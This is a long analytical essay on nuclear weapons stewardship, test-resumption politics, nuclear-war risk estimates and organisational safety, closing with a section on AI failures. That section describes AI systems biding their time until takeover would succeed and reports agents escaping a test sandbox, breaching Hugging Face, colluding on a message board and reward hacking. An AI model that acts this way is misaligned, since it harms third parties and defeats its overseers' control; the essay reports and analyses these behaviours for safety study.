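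JASON reviewed the question again in 2019 and was less reassuring, though it did not replace the 100-year estimate with a shorter one. It warned that research on ageing had not received enough priority over the previous decade, and it urged the government to resume making cores as quickly as possible while scientists did the missing work. Opponents of new factories tend to cite the 2006 review, while supporters cite the 2019 one.

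The two reviews conflict less than this suggests. In QMU terms, the 2006 review found that the margin, M, was probably large enough for many decades, while the 2019 review concluded that too little had been done to reduce the uncertainty, U. Accelerated samples cannot remove all the uncertainty, because their damage builds up sixteen times as fast and so has less time to heal. In 2021 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, sent Congress a plan for further research.

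The government decided to make new cores without waiting for the results. Congress has ordered the NNSA to be able to make 80 a year by 2030, a deadline the agency has said it will miss. Los Alamos finished the first new core approved for the stockpile under this effort in October 2024. New cores would be useful if the old ones deteriorated sooner than expected, but they would also bring small manufacturing differences that scientists have to assess without a test explosion.

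### Ten years of failed ignition

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore provided a harder check on the codes. Its 192 lasers heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays compress a peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium. Scientists wanted ignition, which here meant getting more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered.

When the facility opened in 2009, its scientists expected to succeed by 2012 based on their simulations, but the best shots fell far short. The real capsules collapsed less evenly than the simulated ones, and material from the shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Researchers spent years changing the capsules and the laser pulses. In August 2021 one shot released about 1.3 megajoules, but several attempts to repeat it produced at most half as much.

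On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times as much. The lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the experiment was far from a practical way to generate power. By April 2025 the record energy release was 8.6 megajoules.

Ignition gave weapon scientists a way to study fusing material in the laboratory. Whether it vindicated their codes is less clear, since their prediction of when it would happen was off by ten years. The laboratories can reply that nobody had ever ignited such a capsule, whereas the calculations for warheads can be checked against a thousand explosions. That is a good reason to trust a calculation for a warhead very similar to a tested one. The further a new design departs from the tested ones, the less those explosions can support the calculation, and the closer it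 comes to the untested position of the capsule in 2009.

The scientists could also learn from failure safely. Each failed shot destroyed a capsule, hurt nobody and produced measurements the same day, so they could change one thing and try again. They achieved ignition through ordinary trial and error on a small scale, which isn't possible with the rest of the weapon.

### New designs and fading skills

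Goodwin believes that stewardship has made it possible to design new weapons without testing them. The main objection is that a code fitted to old designs may give wrong results for new ones. In an early example from the United States, engineers replaced the high explosive in the W52 warhead during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and calculated that it would still work. When the laboratories tested the changed design in 1963, it produced only a small fraction of the expected yield.

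Computers and codes are far better now, and scientists have hundreds of later tests to compare them with. The NNSA also tries to stay close to designs it has tested. It has said that the W93, a warhead planned for submarine missiles, will draw on such designs and will not need a test explosion. This is a reasonable answer as long as officials keep to it, but it narrows Goodwin's claim, because "new" then means a new arrangement of familiar parts.

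Another worry is that designers' knowledge could be lost. After interviewing American weapon designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that much of what the designers knew was tacit. They had learned it by designing devices and seeing how the devices performed, and could not fully write it down. A designer had to judge, for example, whether a small change was safe to ignore or whether a calculation could be trusted. If countries stopped designing and testing for long enough, MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested, nuclear weapons might to some extent be "uninvented", and people who wanted them back would have to relearn much of the work.

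Goodwin tells two stories that support them, although he does not share their conclusion. In 1973 the government wanted Los Alamos to build small warheads using Livermore's methods, and it ordered Livermore's designers to go there and teach them, which suggests that sending the drawings was not enough. In the second story, Los Alamos developed the best insensitive high explosive but did not fully understand the miniaturisation methods needed to use it, and its first nuclear tests failed. Livermore then copied the explosive and succeeded. Goodwin spent much of his career at Livermore, so he may be a little generous to it, but the failed tests show that competent designers could miss a problem in their calculations and discover it only in a test explosion.

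Tacit knowledge can disappear from factories too. When the NNSA began refurbishing the W76 submarine warhead in the 2000s, workers could not reproduce a secret material known as Fogbank. Few records of the process survived, and most of the people who had made the material were gone. Even after the new workers rebuilt the process, the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, and that the modern supplier was removing the impurity. The original workers hadn't known it mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would not have solved the problem.

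The laboratories reply that their scientists get practice from refurbishing warheads, predicting the results of subcritical and hydrodynamic experiments, and reviewing each other's work. A young designer does learn from a wrong prediction, but only about part of the explosion. The Fogbank engineers also solved their problem without a nuclear test, by analysing the material. But a designer who was thirty at the last test in 1992 was sixty-four in 2026, and soon nobody at the laboratories will have compared a forecast of a full explosion with the result.

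MacKenzie and Spinardi were probably too pessimistic about how quickly the skills would fade. Thirty years after they wrote, the United States was designing warheads again. It is harder to tell whether the new designers' judgment is as good as their predecessors', because designers used to check their judgment with test explosions.

### The call to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department is responsible for such tests and already carries out many kinds that involve no nuclear explosion. Russia had just tested new delivery systems, so some people thought Trump meant missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright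 said the tests under discussion would be "noncritical explosions" of the other parts of a weapon.

The laboratories had not asked for an explosive test. According to Goodman and Mallin, the laboratory directors had completed the annual certification on 22 September, less than six weeks before the announcement. President Vladimir Putin said Russia would take reciprocal measures if the United States resumed testing, and he reportedly asked his officials to draft options.

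Supporters of testing argued that the United States was the only country keeping to zero yield. NIPP (2025), an American research institute that favours strong nuclear forces, cited State Department findings that Russia had carried out experiments with some nuclear yield. In February 2026 American officials also accused China of exploding a device at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 (TAG24, *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*). China called the accusations "outright lies".

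The officials said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity that weakens the seismic waves. A common formula for explosions in hard rock relates the magnitude, m, to the yield, Y, in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

By the formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tons of TNT. But setting off the explosion in a suitable cavity might weaken the signal about seventyfold, so the same magnitude could come from nearly 400 tons. The formula is unreliable for such small explosions, and it cannot show whether the explosive was nuclear. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, takes the magnitude as evidence of a test far larger than the tiny ones that governments had previously argued about. The magnitude is consistent with such a test but does not prove that one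 took place.

The Hoover Institution notes that Russia and China have both declared moratoria on nuclear testing without defining what counts as a nuclear test. They may therefore not regard a very small nuclear yield as a violation. From a distance, an experiment just above the threshold of criticality looks much the same as one just below it.

If the accusations are true, Russian and Chinese scientists have data that American scientists lack, but that doesn't mean the United States needs it. Jill Hruby, who has run both Sandia and the NNSA, said that low-yield tests would provide more information but that stewardship does not require them. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would let them catch up on nuclear knowledge. China would gain most, because it has carried out far fewer tests than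 the United States.

Some advocates wanted testing for diplomatic reasons. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, they had argued that a test could help Washington negotiate a three-way arms deal with Russia and China. Evidence from stewardship can't settle that argument, because it depends on how rival governments would react. They might agree to negotiate or start testing too.

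Yeaw said in February that the United States would resume testing, but not huge explosions in the atmosphere. In March another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out full-scale underground explosions, according to Republic World's *Top US Official Does Not Rule Out Resuming Underground Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). Later in the year Yeaw was still arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

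On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a large underground explosion in Nevada using chemical explosives (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the agency wanted to get better at detecting the kind of hidden nuclear test it suspected China of conducting. Better detection would do more than an American nuclear test to help settle whether China had conducted one.

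Inspectors at the test sites could help more. Kimball (2025), who directs the Arms Control Association, proposed technical talks among the five long-established nuclear powers on how to resolve suspicions about very small tests. By October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

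By early December 2026 the United States had not announced an explosive nuclear test, but it was considering new weapons. On 24 November Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked the Pentagon to explain its plans for new lower-yield designs, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*. If the government orders such a weapon, the laboratories will have to say how far it can depart from the designs they tested before 1992. The further it departs, the harder it will be for them to justify a small U and the easier for others to argue for a test.

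## What a record without nuclear war can prove

Weapon scientists can check their computer codes against a thousand past nuclear tests, but people who estimate the risk of nuclear war know only that none has happened yet. Many officials and scholars take that as evidence that governments have managed their weapons well. How strongly the record supports this view depends on how likely the same record would have been under bad management.

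### What eighty-one years can rule out

Eighty-one years have passed since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If each year was an independent trial with the same risk of nuclear war, the 95 percent calculation used for weapon accidents gives an upper bound on that risk of about 3.6 percent a year.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of eighty-one years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
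| 0.25% | 82% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

So the yearly risk of nuclear war has probably not averaged 5 or 10 percent. A yearly risk of 1 percent fits the record well enough, and it would mean a 56 percent chance of nuclear war in the next eighty-one years.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that the yearly risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 3 percent. After eighty-one years without a nuclear war, they should give those figures probabilities of about 64, 31 and 6 percent. The record makes the 3 percent figure much harder to believe, but the 1 percent figure is nearly as believable as it was at the start.

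The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk plainly changed. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, so for four years there could be no war with nuclear weapons on both sides. Counting from 1949 raises the bound only slightly, to 3.8 percent. A bigger problem is that the danger probably came in bursts. Suppose the Cuban missile crisis carried a 30 percent chance of nuclear war and each remaining year a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of no nuclear war over the whole period would then be about 65 percent, which is higher than under a steady annual risk of 1 percent. The future risk would depend almost entirely on whether such a crisis happened again, and we could learn little about that from any number of quiet years.

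The years without nuclear war are also not independent of each other. Governments keep the same doctrines and warning systems for decades, so a hidden fault in one of them is present every year until someone finds it. If that fault would cause a war only in a severe crisis, the years without such a crisis have not tested it.

The accident record is even weaker evidence. The thirty-two American accidents in Donnell's count give an upper bound of about 9 percent on the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion. The bound rises to 17 percent if half of the accidents involved weapons without their cores, which could not have caused one. Stevens wrote in his history of Sandia's safety work, which the National Security Archive published in 2022, that the public should realise these risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

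### If nobody were left to keep the record

A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to notice that the record had ended. If a thousand planets each had a 3 percent yearly risk of nuclear war and another thousand each had a 0.1 percent risk, about 85 of the more dangerous planets and 922 of the safer ones would avoid war for eighty-one years. If every war killed everyone on its planet, all the survivors would see a record without nuclear war, whichever kind of planet they lived on.

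Philosophers disagree about whether a clean record tells these people anything. On one view it does, because someone who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on can reason that, among planets with people on them, the safer ones outnumber the dangerous ones by about eleven to one. The ordinary calculation, which ignores the fact that only survivors can observe a record, gives the same ratio. Other philosophers think people should take their own existence as given and ask only what they would then expect to see. On that view, the clean record is worthless as evidence.

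This makes little difference for nuclear war. Even if more than five billion people died of famine, as estimated, some three billion would survive, and they would know there had been a war. If one war in ten left no survivors, people would still be living on about 908 of the thousand dangerous planets, and 9.4 percent of those planets would have a clean record, compared with 8.5 percent if no war caused extinction. The difference would be much larger for a danger that usually killed everyone.

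### Estimates from parts of the path to war

To estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened, engineers often break it into steps and estimate the probability of the steps that have happened. Hellman recommends this method for nuclear war in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Hellman estimates the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent.

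Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled one route in more detail, a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to a disaster and of which ones have to happen together. The main branch comes down to a multiplication:

launches per year = serious false alarms per year × share that reach the leader × chance that the leader launches

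Other branches of the model cover terrorist attacks that resemble a missile strike, and crises, in which officers might act on weaker evidence. Each year from 1977 to 1983, American warning centres held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences about possible attacks, and either none or two at a more serious level. The researchers took 2 percent as the most likely yearly chance of a crisis and assumed it would last 13 to 30 days. They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range.

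The average result was a 2 percent risk per year and the median was 0.9 percent. Nine-tenths of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent, so the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. Assuming leaders would never believe an alarm in quiet times, the median drops to 0.3 percent.

Most of the trouble is in the last factor. No leader is known to have launched on a false alarm, and the researchers knew of only one, Yeltsin in 1995, who had explicitly considered it. For an event that has happened in none of n cases, they used a standard formula that begins by treating every probability p from zero to one as equally likely:

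f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

The average of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), so one case without a launch gives an average of one in three, which mostly reflects the starting assumption. Oddly, the estimated risk per alarm also rises when the model contains fewer false alarms, because it then contains fewer examples of officers dismissing them. Halving the number of false alarms therefore reduces the total estimated risk by less than half.

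Barrett and Hellman both arrive at roughly 1 percent, but their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the chance of a crisis from Hellman. The estimates also differ in scope, since Hellman's includes every route to a full-scale war and Barrett's includes only mistaken launches. If both were exactly right, there would be almost no risk of somebody starting such a war on purpose.

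The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. An error in the chance that a leader launches would affect both figures, so the comparison could be roughly right even if each figure is wrong.

### Asking experts and forecasters

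In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A sample of the American public said 10 percent. Spread over twenty years, these are yearly risks of about 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5 percent.

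Participants took the work seriously, spending a median of nine hours on the two surveys. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a scored record of predicting nuclear wars. Earlier surveys are also hard to score. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because it implied an 80 percent chance of no attack. Most of the specialists were also thinking of attacks by terrorists.

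The answers about particular events may be more informative. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. An accidental detonation outside a test would not change the median forecast, so participants apparently saw it as weak evidence about war. The median specialist thought that a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter, but saw only a 15 percent chance that anyone would set one up. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a summary of the same research, participants gave less weight to two better-known proposals: a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the American president's sole authority to launch them.

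Congress also asked for advice on how to estimate these risks. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) identified seven kinds of path to nuclear war, including a deliberate preventive attack, escalation from a smaller conflict and a mistaken response to a warning. It found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of any of them, and often only expert opinion. It did not give its own probability estimate, and suggested that comparing the risks of different options might help officials more than estimating the total risk.

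Officials have had a numerical limit for warhead accidents since 1968. But RAND found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method of assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, let alone a limit for it.

### Two theories of dangerous organisations

Scholars disagree about how safe an organisation can make a dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons. In the 1980s some researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people did hazardous work every day with remarkably few accidents. They concluded that a well-run organisation can be much more reliable than the people in it. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they thought these organisations shared: leaders put safety first, backups cover for failures, staff train constantly and learn from near misses, and the people closest to a problem have the authority to act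 on it.

Nuclear forces had most of these features. The United States spent heavily on backups, drilled its crews and forbade anyone to be alone with a weapon. Around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, its B-52s flew about 20 million miles on alert without a reported crash. Governments deliberately left out one feature, the freedom of crews to make their own decisions, because no government wants a bomber crew to decide when to use a hydrogen bomb.

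The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he blamed the Three Mile Island accident on the reactor system, not its operators. *Perrow's "System Accidents"* explains the two properties that worried him: interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling, where trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Perrow thought a system with both was bound to have serious accidents eventually, however careful the staff.

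Weapon scientists worried that if one weapon in a bomber or a storage site detonated, it might set off its neighbours, a literal kind of tight coupling that they called POPCORN. According to the National Security Archive, Los Alamos scientists considered the danger in 1960 and again in 1975, when a letter to the government said "there may be a problem".

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, because these forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. He found records in formerly secret archives of bombers that got lost and flew into the Soviet warning net, officers who tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders, and an unstable pilot who deliberately turned on the arming switches of his bombs.

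Several of Sagan's cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The wrong alarm sounded at an air base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another, about an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that was due for a test when the crisis began. The Air Force armed other missiles there with nuclear warheads, then fired the test missile over the Pacific on schedule, apparently without anyone considering how the launch might look to Moscow.

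Sagan summarised his explanation in a conference paper, *Limits of safety* (1995). Extra safety devices make a complex organisation more complex and often share a hidden weakness. Because the organisation's parts are tightly coupled, a failure then spreads before anyone can contain it. People inside the organisation also have their own interests, which limit what it learns from accidents.

In *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Schlosser's book about the Damascus accident, Sagan argued that a backup can make people careless because each person relies on someone else to check. He thought this was why nobody noticed the six nuclear missiles that left Minot in 2007. The aircrew believed they were carrying conventional weapons, so if the bomber had got into trouble they would not have followed the emergency procedures for nuclear ones.

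Damascus is one of his examples of an organisation protecting itself. The Air Force blamed Livingston, the airman who died, for switching on a fan without orders, but his surviving partner strongly disputed this. The secretary of the Air Force told reporters that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate" and that accidents happen. Secrecy can have the same effect even when nobody is trying to avoid blame. Stevens wrote his history for wide distribution among weapon specialists, but the Energy Department gave it a higher classification than he intended. Outsiders waited eight years for a censored copy.

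### How each theory reads the same events

| Event | Evidence for reliability | Evidence for Perrow and Sagan |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro crash, 1961 | The last safety switch held | One crash damaged or activated three of the four safeguards |
| Lost contact with Thule, 1961 | A bomber overhead gave a separate check | One switch carried both lines |
| False alarms, June 1980 | Officers noticed that displays disagreed | One faulty chip made bomber crews start their engines |
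| Minot missiles, 2007 | The Air Force found the error and replaced senior leaders | People skipped every check for 36 hours |

Defenders of each theory can explain every row of the table, which is a problem for both. If a close call ends safely, optimists can say the organisation coped and pessimists can say it nearly failed. Sagan's evidence does show that nuclear forces made serious errors. But by his own account, the reliability researchers claimed only that good organisations can make up for human weakness, which is what happens when a backup catches a mistake.

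In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory covers only a very small class of accidents and that its main concepts are badly defined. Without an agreed measure of complexity or coupling, it is hard to predict which systems should fail, or how often. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war do not contradict the theory if it predicts only that an accident will happen eventually.

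Others think the two camps have been arguing about different things. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that both confuse reliability with safety. Nuclear weapons show the difference clearly. The weak link in an ENDS warhead makes the warhead safer by failing early. A crew that carries out every launch order quickly and correctly is reliable, but its reliability would be disastrous if a false alarm had deceived the leader who gave the order.

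We can learn more from the close calls by asking whether whatever stopped each one was put there for that purpose. The bomber over Thule and the separate displays in 1980 were. But nobody had planned for an officer to race down a runway in Wisconsin, and in the Moorestown alarm of 1962 the warning officers were certain it was false only when the predicted time of impact passed. By this test, good management deserves credit for a fair number of the escapes but not all. The unplanned ones cluster in the week of the Cuban missile crisis, when a mistake would have mattered most.

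The engineers complicate Sagan's point about self-interest. Sandia was a bureaucracy too, but some of its people built their careers on finding faults, and they found many that no accident had yet revealed. In the case of the W69, organisations blocked learning for years, but the people they blocked worked inside the same weapons programme. An organisation's selfish interests may matter less than whether someone inside it benefits from finding problems and has the standing to report them.

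### Deterrence, taboo and luck

Even perfect management would not stop a leader who wanted a nuclear war. Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no leader has started one. Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed away in 1962, and both plainly feared what would happen if they didn't. In other cases, such as the border wars between nuclear-armed states, fear is much harder to separate from other motives for restraint. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers at peace even without nuclear weapons.

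Deterrence also complicates the idea that less risk is always better, because part of the danger may have been helping to keep the peace. In Schelling's account, leaders are cautious partly because a crisis might get out of hand. If they came to believe that it couldn't, some might push harder. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and it is a poor reason to tolerate faulty warning computers.

Deterrence does not easily explain why states have also refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies that could not retaliate with them. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, though both lost. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons would be wrong in a way that using other weapons is not. Leaders were aware of the taboo by 1953, when Secretary of State John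 Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that it would somehow have to be destroyed.

The superpowers also had practical reasons for restraint. Guerrillas in a jungle are poor targets, allies would have been horrified, and using the bomb in a small war might have drawn in the other superpower. The taboo may also be weaker than it looks. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of the Americans surveyed approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save the lives of American soldiers in a hypothetical war. Public opinion might therefore not deter a president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon.

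McNamara, who was defense secretary during the Cuban crisis, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. Neither deterrence nor a taboo explains why a false alarm ends safely, since the leader in that case believes the other side has already attacked. If luck mattered, these events could quite easily have ended differently, and supporting that claim requires a numerical estimate of the probability that they would have.

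Bennett counts thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation. If each had a one in ten chance of ending in an explosion, the chance of escaping all thirteen was about 25 percent, compared with about 88 percent if each had a one in a hundred chance. We were lucky in the first case, while luck mattered little in the second. People who agree on every fact about Goldsboro can still disagree about which figure is closer, because nobody knows how often that kind of switch would have failed in a crash.

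More than one of these explanations can be true. Fear of retaliation probably did the most to keep leaders from choosing war in the worst crises, while the taboo probably mattered more in wars against weaker enemies. The evidence for good management is strongest for the safety of the warheads, because engineers can point to particular faults they found and removed. The evidence that good management prevented nuclear war is weaker, because several false alarms reached people who had only minutes to decide and had to rely on their own judgment.

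### Evidence from other nuclear-armed states

Almost all of this evidence is American. Congress held inquiries, engineers wrote memoirs and researchers sued or petitioned for documents. Outsiders know about Soviet close calls largely from former officers. Britain has released some records, but very little is public about accidents in China, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

A government can hide a burned bomb much more easily than a nuclear explosion, so outsiders can be fairly sure that no country has had an unintended nuclear explosion of any size. They do not know how many accidents there have been. If they learned that other countries had had another hundred accidents like the thirty-two American ones, the upper bound on the risk per accident would fall from 9 to about 2 percent, but it would be alarming that accidents were so common.

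Estimates of the risk of nuclear war have the same bias. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russian warning systems worked much like American ones, and their false-alarm figures stop in 1983. Williams and colleagues recruited about as many specialists from South Asia as from the United States, but very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

Sagan expected new nuclear states to have more accidents than the United States did, because they usually have less money for safeguards and some have armies that civilians struggle to control. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz answered that a small arsenal is easier to guard, and that a government that has sacrificed a great deal for a few bombs will look after them. Neither had many cases to test his view on. India and Pakistan have both been openly nuclear-armed only since 1998, and twenty-eight years without a nuclear war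 between them are consistent with a risk as high as 10 percent a year.

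## Whether AI failures will be small enough to learn from

Nuclear-armed states have had few crises to learn from, whereas AI companies have more failures than they can study. Their systems make mistakes every day, nearly all harmless, and engineers correct many of the causes. Engineers can keep learning by trial and error if the worst failures are larger versions of these mistakes. But if the worst failures are different in kind, the small ones may be as poor a guide to them as accidents with removable-core bombs were to the safety of sealed-pit weapons.

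### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, argued in 2022 that developers would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making a system reliably pursue what people intend. The critical try is the first time anyone runs a system that could defeat its overseers. If that system turns against them, they cannot switch it off, find the fault and build a better one. He expects a failure more like a large nuclear war, with nobody left to investigate, than an unintended detonation.

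Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that all the evidence about alignment has to come from AI systems too weak to defeat humanity, and that the methods based on this evidence then have to work on a system strong enough to do so.

In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem with sending probes to Mars. NASA's engineers had designed the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio so that they could correct faults after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update for its battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They lost contact for good, so they could not send another update to correct the mistake.

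Another probe, Mars Observer, disappeared in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in weightlessness, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced. NASA understood the relevant physics almost perfectly, far better than anyone understands how an AI system produces its behaviour.

AI adds a difficulty that space probes do not have, because an AI system may behave differently when it is too weak to win. Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion. A thief who wants the billion has good reason to return the ten, and a system that reasons well and wants control has good reason to cooperate while it is weak. A test that is safe because the system cannot win therefore can't show what the system would do if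 it could.

This argument holds even if AI's abilities grow gradually. In 1940 the German army took days to cross the Ardennes forest, where the French fortifications were weak. That was still too little time for France to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

### Why others expect more chances

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims. People may have to succeed on the first critical try, but that does not mean they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

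Supporters of gradual deployment add that companies release models in steps, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility. If training gives models a tendency to deceive people or exceed their authority, they argue, it should appear first in a model not yet capable of hiding it. Engineers can then see which safety methods stop working as models improve. Rival companies will also have powerful systems, which might help contain one that went wrong. Yudkowsky replies that a plan to have AI systems restrain each other must also work the first time.

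His strongest answer is that a capable system might wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system values taking control at 1, getting caught at −9 and carrying on as before at 0. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth:

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is above zero only when p is above 90 percent. Successive models with 5, 30, 60 and 85 percent chances of success would all behave well. The first model to make an attempt would probably succeed, and the good behaviour of the earlier models would have reassured everyone.

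Gradualists find this implausible, because it requires nearly perfect judgment from systems that are not perfect at anything else. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of each model, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging its position and acting too early. The chance that at least one copy of a given model does so is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Over four generations of models, the figure rises to about 98 percent. But this assumes that the copies err independently, even though they all have the same training. If all 1,000 would reach the same judgment, they provide little more warning than one copy would. Common-cause failure can therefore affect the warnings too.

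A commenter on *Irretrievability* says the dispute is over how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for the critical one, and that the essay cannot settle it. That seems right. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to expect a gap between the safe tests and the critical try, but no way to measure it. His opponents' reasons for expecting warnings are also good, but a repair that works on a weak system might still fail on a strong one. They also concede that people could get many warnings and waste them all.

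### What makes a small failure useful

A small failure can help prevent a large one only if the two share a cause. Nobody could learn from the crash at Palomares how a government would react to a nuclear explosion. Someone also has to notice the small failure and report it honestly, and engineers need time to correct the cause before they build the next system. A company could meet most of these conditions but find the cause of an incident too late, after it had trained a new model in the same way.

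### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which could use tools and work for long periods without a person directing them. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep them away from the internet and from each other.

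The isolation failed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The agents obtained internal passwords and keys and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI said its own customers' data were unaffected.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as out of bounds and unethical but joined because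 they expected it to help the group.

The damage was limited, but the agents happened to choose Hugging Face as their target. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that an attack on a more critical organisation with weaker security could have done far more harm.

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The causes may differ from OpenAI's, because a misconfigured test may present less of a barrier than the one OpenAI's agents got through. Still, two companies lost control of the same kind of test within a few months, so it is hard to attribute the failures to one company's unusual mistake.

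### What caused it

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when it completes a task, which makes whatever it did more likely in future. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and got the reward. This kind of cheating became more common during the training that produced the main model in the attack, and so did probing parts of the environment unrelated to the task.

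The test made matters worse because some of its tasks were apparently impossible. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules.

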